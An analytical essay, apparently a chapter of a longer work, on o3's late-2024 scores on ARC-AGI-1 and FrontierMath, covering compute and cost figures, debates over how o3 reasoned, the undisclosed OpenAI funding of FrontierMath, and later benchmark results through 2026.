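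There had been some warning of o3's result in o1's scores. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces Knoop's list, which puts the full o1 at 32% on its high setting and o1 pro, a more expensive version, at about 50%. The list mixes results from different task sets, so the differences between models are only approximate. Even so, o3 would have been less of a shock to someone who knew these scores than to someone who compared it only with GPT-4o's 5%.

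### The December scores

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested o3-preview at OpenAI's request in two settings, one with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and one with 1,024. The first four columns below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The last column is the number of tokens divided by the number of tasks and the number of samples per task.

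| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

For the semi-private tasks, the division is

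33,500,000 ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700

Each attempt was therefore about equally long in both settings, and the higher score came from making more attempts. On the public tasks, however, attempts in the larger setting used only half as many tokens on average, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

Going from 6 samples to 1,024 is about 7.4 doublings, and the score rose by 11.8 points, so the average gain was

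11.8 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 1.6 points per doubling

Greenblatt gained about 3 points per doubling, but he started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. o3-preview's gain per doubling may also have varied around its average. If it chose its answers by majority vote, most of the benefit could have come early, because gains from voting usually flatten out before 100 samples. If all 11.8 points had come by the hundredth sample, the gain up to then would have been 2.9 points per doubling. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the gains came steadily or mostly early.

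With only 100 tasks, luck also matters. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is approximately

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 4.3 points for the lower semi-private score and 3.3 points for the higher one. The 87.5% is therefore too close to 85% to show that o3-preview would pass the target on a fresh set of similar tasks. But luck can't explain the improvement over earlier systems.

With six samples, o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, 22 points more than the best earlier entry on the commercial leaderboard. That entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% under the same spending limit. The gain is about 70 points when measured against OpenAI's GPT models, which ARC Prize pointed out had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, but people had already done much better than 5% by building extra software around language models.

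That is still a very large gain, and o3-preview apparently needed less help to achieve it. Mitchell reports that its prompt was very simple. The model received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In June Patel had suggested that models might do much better on ARC-AGI once they could handle images natively, and Chollet had replied that small grids were easy to read as text. o3's score supports Chollet's view.

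OpenAI could in principle have seen the semi-private tasks before, because ARC Prize had sent them to OpenAI's servers when testing GPT-4o and o1-preview. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also treat a gap of more than 10 points between the public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting to tasks the system has seen. o3-preview's gaps were 7 and 4 points. It scored lower on the semi-private tasks, which gives no sign that it had memorised them, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

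### What the test cost

ARC Prize has twice changed its dollar figures for running o3, though the test itself did not change. Willison (2024) recorded the original figure on the day of the announcement, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, as $6,677 for the public tasks with six samples. This works out at $60 per million tokens, the price of o1. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro in March 2025 and to that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. At the o3-pro price, a semi-private task cost about $26 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

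The results table still gives $66,772 for the public tasks with six samples, ten times the original cost. This figure seems not to have been updated in the last revision. At $80 per million tokens, 111 million tokens would cost $8,880.

The price changes affect whether the entry met the $10,000 limit. The o3-preview run that took first place on the leaderboard, with six samples, used 144.5 million tokens across all 500 tasks. Those tokens would cost $8,670 at the first price and $11,560 at the latest one, which is over the limit.

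Early cost estimates for the larger run were even less reliable. ARC Prize withheld the price but said the run used 172 times as much compute, so Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the public tasks. The published token counts give a factor of only 86 for those tasks, or about $570,000 at the same price per token. Token counts are a better basis for comparing o3-preview with other systems, though they can also mislead if one model does more computation per token than another.

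### Program search or one long chain of thought

Chollet explained o3's success in the post that announced the scores. He still thought ordinary language models only retrieved and applied stored methods, which he called programs, but he now thought the o-series models combined these programs into new ones.

He suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each in effect a program written in ordinary language. A second model might judge which chains were promising, much as AlphaZero evaluates positions while exploring a tree of moves. ARC Prize labels this as speculation, but the post also says such a search is why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

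Nathan Lambert rejected the idea of a tree search on the same day. He had made a similar guess about o1 in September but had since changed his mind. He argued in Interconnects that o3 was one language model writing ordinary chains of thought, with a vote among the answers. He first calculated that, at an estimated price of about $5,000 per task and $60 per million tokens, o3 would have produced some 80 million tokens per task, far too many for a single chain. Spread over 1,024 samples, that was about 78,000 tokens each, which was feasible for one chain. He then noticed that ARC Prize had published the token counts, which gave about 55,000 per sample.

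Lambert thought the high cost was also a sign of a larger underlying model, perhaps two to five times the size of o1's. Because o3 came only three months after o1, he thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had used the same design and training method on a larger scale.

The token counts support Lambert's answer to Chollet's argument about cost. 1,024 separate chains account for the 57 million tokens per task, so o3-preview need not have run a single large search. But the counts don't rule out a separate evaluator, and OpenAI did not say how o3-preview chose its final answers. Lambert and Mitchell assumed that it took a vote.

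The two accounts are also more similar than they sound. When a model writes down a possible rule, finds that it fails on the second example, and tries another, it is searching for a program in a loose sense, even if it only produces one token after another. The accounts differ on whether anything besides the language model directs the search.

Chollet saw two differences between o3 and the kind of program search he had long recommended. First, running a Python program on the example grids shows for certain whether it works on them, while a model has to judge a program written in ordinary language and may misjudge it on unfamiliar problems. Second, he believed o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, so it could not learn to reason on its own, as AlphaZero learns a game. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon cast doubt on the second point by learning to write useful chains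 of thought without human examples of reasoning.

Willison found Chollet's description of o3 persuasive and wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model. Mitchell preferred to call it a system that included a language model, but would not choose between Chollet's and Lambert's descriptions until more details came out.

### Were Chollet and Knoop wrong?

Knoop's forecast of three or four years was about the grand prize, which o3 did not win. The prize required published code and a model that could run offline on one old chip, and o3 met neither condition. Chollet and Knoop had set these conditions before o3's result. In June, they told Patel that if someone beat the benchmark privately, they would keep the prize open until someone published a version that others could reproduce.

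Knoop had also made broader predictions, which held up poorly. He had said that ARC-AGI would take years to solve, but o3-preview passed 85% on the semi-private tasks in just over six months. In October, eight weeks before OpenAI announced its result, he had said that the solution would not come from a commercial lab training massive models.

In June, Chollet had said he doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. o3-preview scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 75.7% with six, the latter about one standard error short of 80%. The result did not strictly refute him, because he had only expressed doubt, but it clearly went against what he expected. He could argue that o3 had trained on the benchmark, or that it was not a language model in the sense he meant.

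OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. This makes the comparison with o1-preview and GPT-4o less fair, since ARC Prize does not report such training for them. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the puzzles had helped.

However, training on 300 puzzles was not cheating by the standard Chollet set in June. He had objected to training on millions of puzzles to cover the test in advance, but he had accepted some training to give a model the core knowledge, and had published the training set in 2019 for that purpose. The charge of cheating would be much stronger if OpenAI had also generated large numbers of similar puzzles. Mitchell saw no sign that it had, but she was not certain, and OpenAI gave no further details.

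The other defence depends on what Chollet meant by "language model". In June he criticised models that retrieve stored programs and apply them. He wrote in December that o3 had overcome this limitation, and that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same results. GPT-4o's 5% fits his long-standing claim that larger models trained in the old way would not solve ARC-AGI.

But Patel had been defending more than the old kind of training. The believers in scaling whose views he reported had expected developers to add test-time compute through reinforcement learning, probably within a couple of years. Chollet had thought this would be the hard part. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did roughly what the believers had described. A definition of "language model" that excludes o3 for this reason also excludes the development the two sides were arguing about. Chollet was right that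 the models of 2024 lacked something, but he was too pessimistic about how soon a company could add it.

One of Chollet's earlier explanations also looks weaker. In June he blamed the failure of ordinary models partly on their parameters staying frozen while they answer, and praised Jack Cole's method of training a model further on each puzzle. Neither Chollet's account of o3 nor Lambert's includes such training. If they are right about this, a model can adapt to a new puzzle through what it writes, without changing its parameters.

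In September, ARC Prize predicted that systems like o1 would still struggle with problems that required new reasoning. In December, Chollet called o3 "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". Either the prediction had failed for o1's successor within about three months, or many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles didn't require new reasoning.

There was already evidence for the second possibility. In the 2020 contest, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%. Those programs mostly tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. Chollet and colleagues concluded that brute-force search could solve a large part of the benchmark, and that this part therefore gave little information about progress towards AGI. They also noted that the same 100 private tasks had been used in four contests, and that the organisers had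 reported about 10,000 scores to entrants, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden answers.

By December 2024, according to ARC Prize, a large combination of the low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private tasks. The best single entry had scored only 55.5%, so no team was necessarily close to 81%. If ARC Prize calculated the combined score as it did for 2020, it counted a task as solved when any one entry got it right, without requiring a way to tell which entry that was. Still, the score suggests that for most of the tasks, at least one small program running on a single old chip had already found the answer. Even without o3, ARC-AGI-1 might well have been beaten sooner than Knoop expected.

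### Whether o3 had learned the concepts

Chollet was interested in a high score because he thought it would show an ability to form and use abstract concepts. Mitchell liked the benchmark for the same reason. She thought it rested on three assumptions: that a solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, learn each rule from a few examples, and use little computation. To her disappointment, the successful methods in the 2024 contest violated all three assumptions by training on many extra puzzles, multiplying the examples in each task, and generating many candidate answers.

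o3-preview seemed to break fewer of these assumptions, but its computation was enormous. Mitchell first wrote on the social network Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She later withdrew the term, because a trained model was choosing what to write in each of the 1,024 attempts. She now compared the process to heuristic search, in which a program uses learned or built-in judgement to explore the more promising options.

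She mainly questioned whether o3 had solved the puzzles by understanding their concepts. She gave the example of a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well, but played much worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action suited each pattern of pixels, with no general idea of a paddle or a ball. To check o3 for a similar weakness, she wanted researchers to test it on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings. She also wanted a larger private test set, since 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions.

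Some of o3-preview's failures supported this doubt. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. Willison solved one of the missed tasks, which required drawing lines between pairs of blue squares and turning blue every rectangle that a line crossed. Chollet cited failures on very easy tasks as a reason to think o3 was not AGI, and asked the public to look for what the unsolved tasks had in common.

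## How long FrontierMath was expected to last and what o3 scored on it

Most people can solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but probably no single mathematician could solve all of FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024, along with o3's ARC-AGI scores, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The benchmark was six weeks old, and no earlier model had solved more than 2% of it. ARC Prize had run the ARC-AGI test, but OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself. About a month later, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and owned them.

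### The benchmark of November 2024

Epoch AI built FrontierMath because the older maths tests had become too easy. The best models scored over 90% on GSM8K and MATH, and they might have seen some of the questions in training. The new problems came from more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They discussed the problems over encrypted channels and avoided online editors to keep the text out of training data. Epoch published only a handful of sample problems.

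Each problem has a definite answer that software can check. In their announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues explained that a model submits a whole number, or an object such as a matrix or an algebraic expression, and a script compares it with the known solution. One sample problem concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture, in number theory, and another asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Grading is quick and objective because nobody has to read a proof. But the benchmark therefore doesn't test finding proofs, which is most of a research mathematician's work.

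Epoch wanted problems whose answers a solver had less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics, and its reviewers looked for shortcuts. Many answers are numbers of about 30 digits. Some contributors took more care over this than others. One of them, commenting on the early 2025 essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, called guarding against guesses a critical constraint in writing problems. The same commenter noted that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had admitted not fully taking it in.

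Epoch tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could write Python programs, run them and revise their approach after seeing the results. Besiroglu and colleagues described the thinking time as ample, though it reportedly came to a minute or less per question. None of the models solved more than 2% of the about 150 problems used in the first tests, or three problems at most. These scores were too low to show whether o1-preview was better than GPT-4o, which it had easily beaten on AIME.

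### What the early expectations were about

The announcement included comments from the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and thought they were at a different level from olympiad problems. Tao called them extremely challenging. He thought that, without an expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, to work with a modern AI and algebra software.

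People often quote a stronger prediction by Tao, that the problems will "resist AIs for several years", which is not in the announcement. AI World, a website that credits Epoch for the story, includes the quote and connects it with Tier 3, the hardest of the benchmark's three original levels. This fits the announcement, where Tao also comments only on research-level problems. He was not predicting that the overall score would stay near zero for years.

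Some readers missed this distinction as soon as o3's score came out. Birdwatch Archive (2024) records a correction that an X user proposed to one post that evening. The user called the post misleading and pointed out that Tao had meant only the hardest questions, but agreed that o3's result was a significant improvement.

Mathematicians had also made predictions about AI doing research. Epoch AI interviewed Tao, Gowers, the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds and the olympiad expert Evan Chen, who all thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely to do research unassisted within three or four years, but possible within a decade given an effort like the Manhattan Project. He thought that models learned little from failed approaches, and Epoch suggested that reinforcement learning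 of the kind used for o1 might help.

Before o3, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that AI seemed a long way from answering FrontierMath's questions, but added that he had been wrong before. According to Best of AI's summary of his blog post, *Can AI do maths yet?* (2024), o3's score surprised him because he had thought AI was still at undergraduate level. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had said only that he expected machines to beat the test within his lifetime.

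o3's score came as a surprise at Epoch too. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, described the result as "far better than our team expected so soon after release", in a post quoted by Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*.

### How to score 25% without solving the hardest problems

The announcement gave the impression that a typical problem would take an expert hours or days, and it did not mention that the problems came in three tiers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, described the tiers to Pillay for an article published four days after o3's announcement. About 25% of the problems (Tier 1) are at the level of the IMO, so an extremely gifted high-school student could in theory solve them. Half (Tier 2) require a graduate-level education in mathematics. The other 25% (Tier 3) come from the frontier of research, and even the top experts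 in a subject may need several days to solve one.

If a model solves a share a of Tier 1, b of Tier 2 and c of Tier 3, its total score is

score = 0.25a + 0.50b + 0.25c

Very different performances can therefore give the same total:

| Tier 1 solved | Tier 2 solved | Tier 3 solved | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the model solves no Tier 3 problems, which is consistent with Tao's prediction. In the third, it solves a quarter of the problems he expected to stay beyond AI for years. OpenAI gave only the total score, so outsiders could not tell which row was closest to the truth. The software research company Galois, in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, thought it reasonable to assume that many of the solved problems were in Tier 1, but still called the score a remarkable achievement.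 One writer soon corrected an early summary of the o3 announcement after learning about the tiers and deciding that most of the problems were easier than they had seemed.

Later results for o3-mini, the smaller model, don't settle the matter. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of Tier 3 problems, close to its 32% for the whole benchmark, but Epoch found that it solved a much higher share of problems in Tier 1 than in the other tiers.

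The tier labels may also be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* is by a former IMO medallist who was alarmed by the 25% and asked Glazer about it the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. When o3-mini came out, the medallist tried it on problems from a Hungarian school competition. It did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade, and as far as the medallist knew, it could not solve any recent IMO problem. Yet its reported FrontierMath score was at least as high as o3's.

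The essay's explanation is that the format of the answers matters. On AIME, which also asks for numbers, the main idea is usually obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is calculating correctly. Problems that require proofs usually need more original ideas. The writer had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. If many FrontierMath problems turned out to be routine for someone who already knew the field, a model with broad knowledge could solve them without otherwise being good at mathematics.

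Part of the mismatch also came from how long the model was allowed to reason. The writer had used o3-mini through its ordinary chat interface, and Glazer replied that OpenAI's high-scoring run had let the model reason for far longer than users could let it. He had read its chains of thought and found that it was fairly good at noticing its own errors and going back until it found a path it was confident in. The writer had expected the model to mostly repeat itself when given extra time, and accepted this as evidence that test-time compute could help more than the essay had assumed.

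Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes the hardest problems in the original three tiers as suited to an advanced graduate student, and only the newer Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Galois reported that when Epoch was planning Tier 4, it aimed for each problem to need the expertise of a whole mathematics department.

### What OpenAI left out about its run

ARC Prize published the number of samples and tokens behind each of o3's ARC-AGI scores. For FrontierMath, outsiders had a bar chart and a remark in OpenAI's presentation that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time settings". The bar for o3 had a dark lower part and a lighter upper part, and the presenter of AI Explained took the dark part to be the score with a single attempt.

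Epoch did not know either. Glazer wrote in his comments on the essay that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The higher score might have come from extreme amounts of compute, tools, extra software around the model, a majority vote, or some combination of these.

If o3 scored close to 10% in ordinary use, it was still several times better than any earlier model, but more than half of the 25.2% score depended on settings that OpenAI had not explained.

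A majority vote could plausibly have raised the score a great deal, because of the way Epoch protected the benchmark against guessing. When answers are very long numbers, two wrong attempts will seldom agree by chance. Suppose that a model gets a problem right on 5% of its attempts and never makes the same mistake twice. In 100 attempts, the right answer appears at least twice, and so wins the vote, with probability

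1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 96%

Real models repeat their mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller than this. OpenAI did not say whether it had taken a vote or what the run cost. Galois mentions outside estimates of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for the whole benchmark.

The comparison with earlier models is also uneven, because their scores of under 2% came from Epoch's tests and o3's 25.2% came from OpenAI's. Results from the two can differ widely. Epoch later measured 11% for the public version of o3-mini, about a third of OpenAI's figure. But a third of o3's score would still be about 8%, at least four times the previous best.

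Errors in the benchmark probably made o3's score too low. Besiroglu and colleagues first reported that about 1 in 20 sampled problems needed correcting, and in December Besiroglu told Pillay that around 10% had incorrect solutions. But in May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed another 5, or 43% in all.

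A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the official one is wrong. Scores rose for all models after the corrections, though their ranking stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If a third of the problems o3 attempted had wrong official answers, its 25.2% would have been about 38% of the rest. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI used an earlier version of the set in 2024, which may have had a different share of errors.

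Few outsiders had examined even the public problems closely. Four months after Epoch released the sample problem on Artin's conjecture, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that it made no sense as printed. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong, but said models had apparently inferred what he meant from the context.

### Who paid for the problems

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. For the full benchmark, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark. It owns these problems and has access to them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch may test any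 company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

Readers knew none of this when Epoch launched the benchmark on 8 November. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing its involvement. Epoch asked before the launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December it thanked OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

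People therefore judged o3's score believing that FrontierMath was private. The blogger thezvi, in *o3 oh my*, quoted a thread that described FrontierMath and ARC-AGI as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" and the FrontierMath problems as held out. Galois still told its readers that no AI could memorise the problems because the whole set was private, and mentioned OpenAI's access only in a footnote to the article.

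In January 2025 a post on LessWrong alleged that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay* reports that Carina Hong, a mathematician, spoke to six major contributors. None of them had known that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, and most said they might not have taken part if they had.

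Besiroglu replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. He said the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from revealing both who funded the work and OpenAI's access to much of the data. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and had not named the lab.

In its fuller account, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had not prevented it from telling all the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So although the contract is a good explanation for not naming OpenAI, it is a poor one for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved. Epoch said it would contact them individually and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started.

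Some critics thought the contributors had been entitled to know whom they were working for, particularly those who would have refused to help an AI company improve its models. Others objected that people who wanted to create an early warning of dangerous capabilities had given a leading developer a valuable tool for building those capabilities. The economist Romer wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and said OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark in return for privileged access. One participant in the LessWrong discussion agreed that Epoch had acted wrongly but expected the benefit of informing the public to outweigh any speeding up of AI development.

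### What OpenAI's access means for the score

These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to, but the agreement was only verbal, which several people in the discussion found hard to believe. One contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

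The timing gives this statement some support. According to the thread that thezvi quoted, OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the benchmark dated 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement. But Epoch had an earlier version by 22 October, so OpenAI may have had some problems for longer. The score is also weak evidence against straightforward memorisation, because a model that had memorised most of the answers would probably have got more than a quarter of them right.

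OpenAI could have benefited from the problems without training on them. A developer with its own copy of a test can run it on many experimental models and keep the methods that raise the score. Several critics considered this the most valuable kind of access, since good training problems are easier to find than a good measure of progress. A rival that had to wait for Epoch to test its finished models would get much less help. McAleese's denial also covers this use, but again only OpenAI could confirm it.

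In January, Glazer wrote on Reddit that, in his own opinion, the score was legitimate and OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said that Epoch could not vouch for the 25% until it had run an independent test. Epoch was preparing the holdout set for that test, with 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Besiroglu's first reply on LessWrong had given the impression that such a set already existed. In March 2025, one contributor remarked that Epoch still did not seem to have published any results for it.

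The holdout set can catch a model that has memorised official solutions. It offers less protection against a developer willing to pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems from their statements. It is also small. For a model that solves 25% of such problems, the standard error on 50 of them is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

A drop from 25% on the main set to 5% on the holdout would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but a drop to 20% could easily be due to chance.

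## Later tests of o3 and of both benchmarks

Nobody outside OpenAI could use the system that set the December 2024 records. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, testers got much lower scores. At its medium setting, the released o3 solved 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while o3-preview had solved 76% with six samples per task. On FrontierMath, the released o3 solved about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. By July 2026, newer models had reached 85% on both benchmarks and on a harder version of each.

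### Released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its tasks may require the solver to combine several rules, apply rules in sequence, or infer what symbols mean. On average, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

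ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these results on the semi-private sets. o4-mini is a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o3. The setting controls how long each model reasons.

| Setting | Model | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | o3 | $2.52 | 2.9% | 53% |
| Medium | o4-mini | $0.23 | 2.3% | 42% |
| Low | o3 | $1.22 | 1.9% | 41% |
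| Low | o4-mini | $0.05 | 1.6% | 21% |

o3 also had a high setting, but there it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which looks close to o3-preview's 87.5%. However, the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the tasks with no answer tended to be ones that the models also failed at lower settings. If every missing answer counts as wrong, the score is about 30%. If every missing answer would have been right, it is about 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

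OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, with less test-time compute available. The company had tuned the new model for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, although some of the public ones were probably in its training data. Because all these changes came together, we can't tell from the lower score how much o3-preview had gained from training on 300 of the puzzles.

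In December, Chollet wrote for ARC Prize that early tests suggested o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored about 3%. Chollet's estimate was for o3-preview, so these results don't test it directly, but they suggest that 30% was a generous upper limit. They also qualify his description of o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never seen, since the released model rarely solved puzzles that took people five minutes.

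### Why Epoch and OpenAI got different FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI measured a score of 11% for o3-mini at its high setting, while OpenAI had reported 32%. The released version of o3 scored about 10%, according to Dataconomy. TechRepublic reported that o4-mini scored highest; its score was between 15% and 19%.

Glazer noted in his comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had announced a low and a high score for both o3-mini and o3. Epoch's results are close to the low scores, which narrows the disagreement to how OpenAI got the high ones. There are four likely explanations.

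A difference between the tested and released models is a good explanation for o3's differing scores. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for real-world use and speed, which could change benchmark scores. The explanation is weaker for o3-mini, since OpenAI reported the 32% for a model and setting that users could choose. One FrontierMath contributor still suspected that OpenAI had tested a better internal version.

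OpenAI said that o3-mini reached 32% when prompted to use Python. Without Python, the model solved only 20% even with eight tries per problem, so the tool seems to have helped a lot. But Epoch's setup also lets models run Python, so access to it can't explain the gap between OpenAI's results and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model.

In OpenAI's high-scoring run, o3-mini reasoned for far longer than users could allow. Epoch's usual limit in 2025 was 100,000 tokens per problem, but a higher limit alone might not have raised o3-mini's score much. When Epoch later raised the limit tenfold for GPT-5, the score went from 25% to 29%, and some of that gain was chance, because GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems. To gain 20 points, OpenAI would probably have had to make o3-mini reason for longer than it normally did, or combine many attempts.

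**Different problems.** OpenAI tested o3 on a version from November 2024. By the end of February 2025 Epoch's private set had 290 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Suppose that OpenAI's version had 150, the number in Epoch's first tests, and that o3 could solve none of the problems added later. Its score on the larger set would then have been

(0.252 × 150) ÷ 290 ≈ 13%

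That is still above 10%. The same calculation gives o3-mini 17%, compared with Epoch's 11%. So even on this extreme assumption, the change of problems doesn't explain the whole gap, and it explains even less of the gap if OpenAI's version was larger.

For o3-mini, the most convincing explanation is extra compute and whatever software OpenAI used to manage it. For o3, the change of model probably mattered too. Users of the released model could not get the December score, though neither explanation means it was false.

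Later tests also give a little evidence on whether OpenAI benefited from its access to the problems. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and kept 48 of them private. OpenAI could see 28 of these with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

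### A high score and a grasshopper

OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, which was hard to reconcile with the model's failures on school competition problems that required proofs. The former olympiad medallist described these failures in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. In one problem, a grasshopper jumps along the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once, and the model had to determine whether its jumps can also have every possible length exactly once.

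The grasshopper can visit every number and use every jump length without repeating any. It first jumps far beyond every number it has visited. If it goes far enough, it can then jump back to the smallest number it has missed, or make the shortest jump it hasn't used, without repeating a number or a length. By alternating between these two options, it eventually covers them all. Four Hungarian ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved the problem in the month it appeared. o3-mini got the answer wrong every time the medallist gave it the problem.

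A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problem was easy and the method standard, which made the failure more puzzling. If a model can solve a third of FrontierMath and still miss a routine problem, its score is a poor guide to which other problems it can solve. The medallist asked what a future score of 60% would mean. It could come from a model that had become much better at mathematics, or from one that had solved more of the problems that needed few ideas.

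Reasoning systems soon improved at proofs. Glazer had forecast that o3 would easily win olympiad gold. The results of o3-mini suggest that this was wrong, but other reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which ARC Prize (2025) listed among the year's advances.

### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fell

o3-preview had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but only with 1,024 samples per task. A year later a model that people could use did the same. On 11 December 2025 ARC Prize announced that it had verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, in a post that Willison quoted.

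Models took longer to do well on ARC-AGI-2. In early December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The company Poetiq did better by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposed, checked and refined solutions. The loop raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. That is about 14.5 points for each tenfold increase in cost, so adding test-time compute through an external loop still helped a model that already reasoned at length.

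GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, 13 months after the benchmark came out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.5's successor scored above 90% on both versions of ARC-AGI by July.

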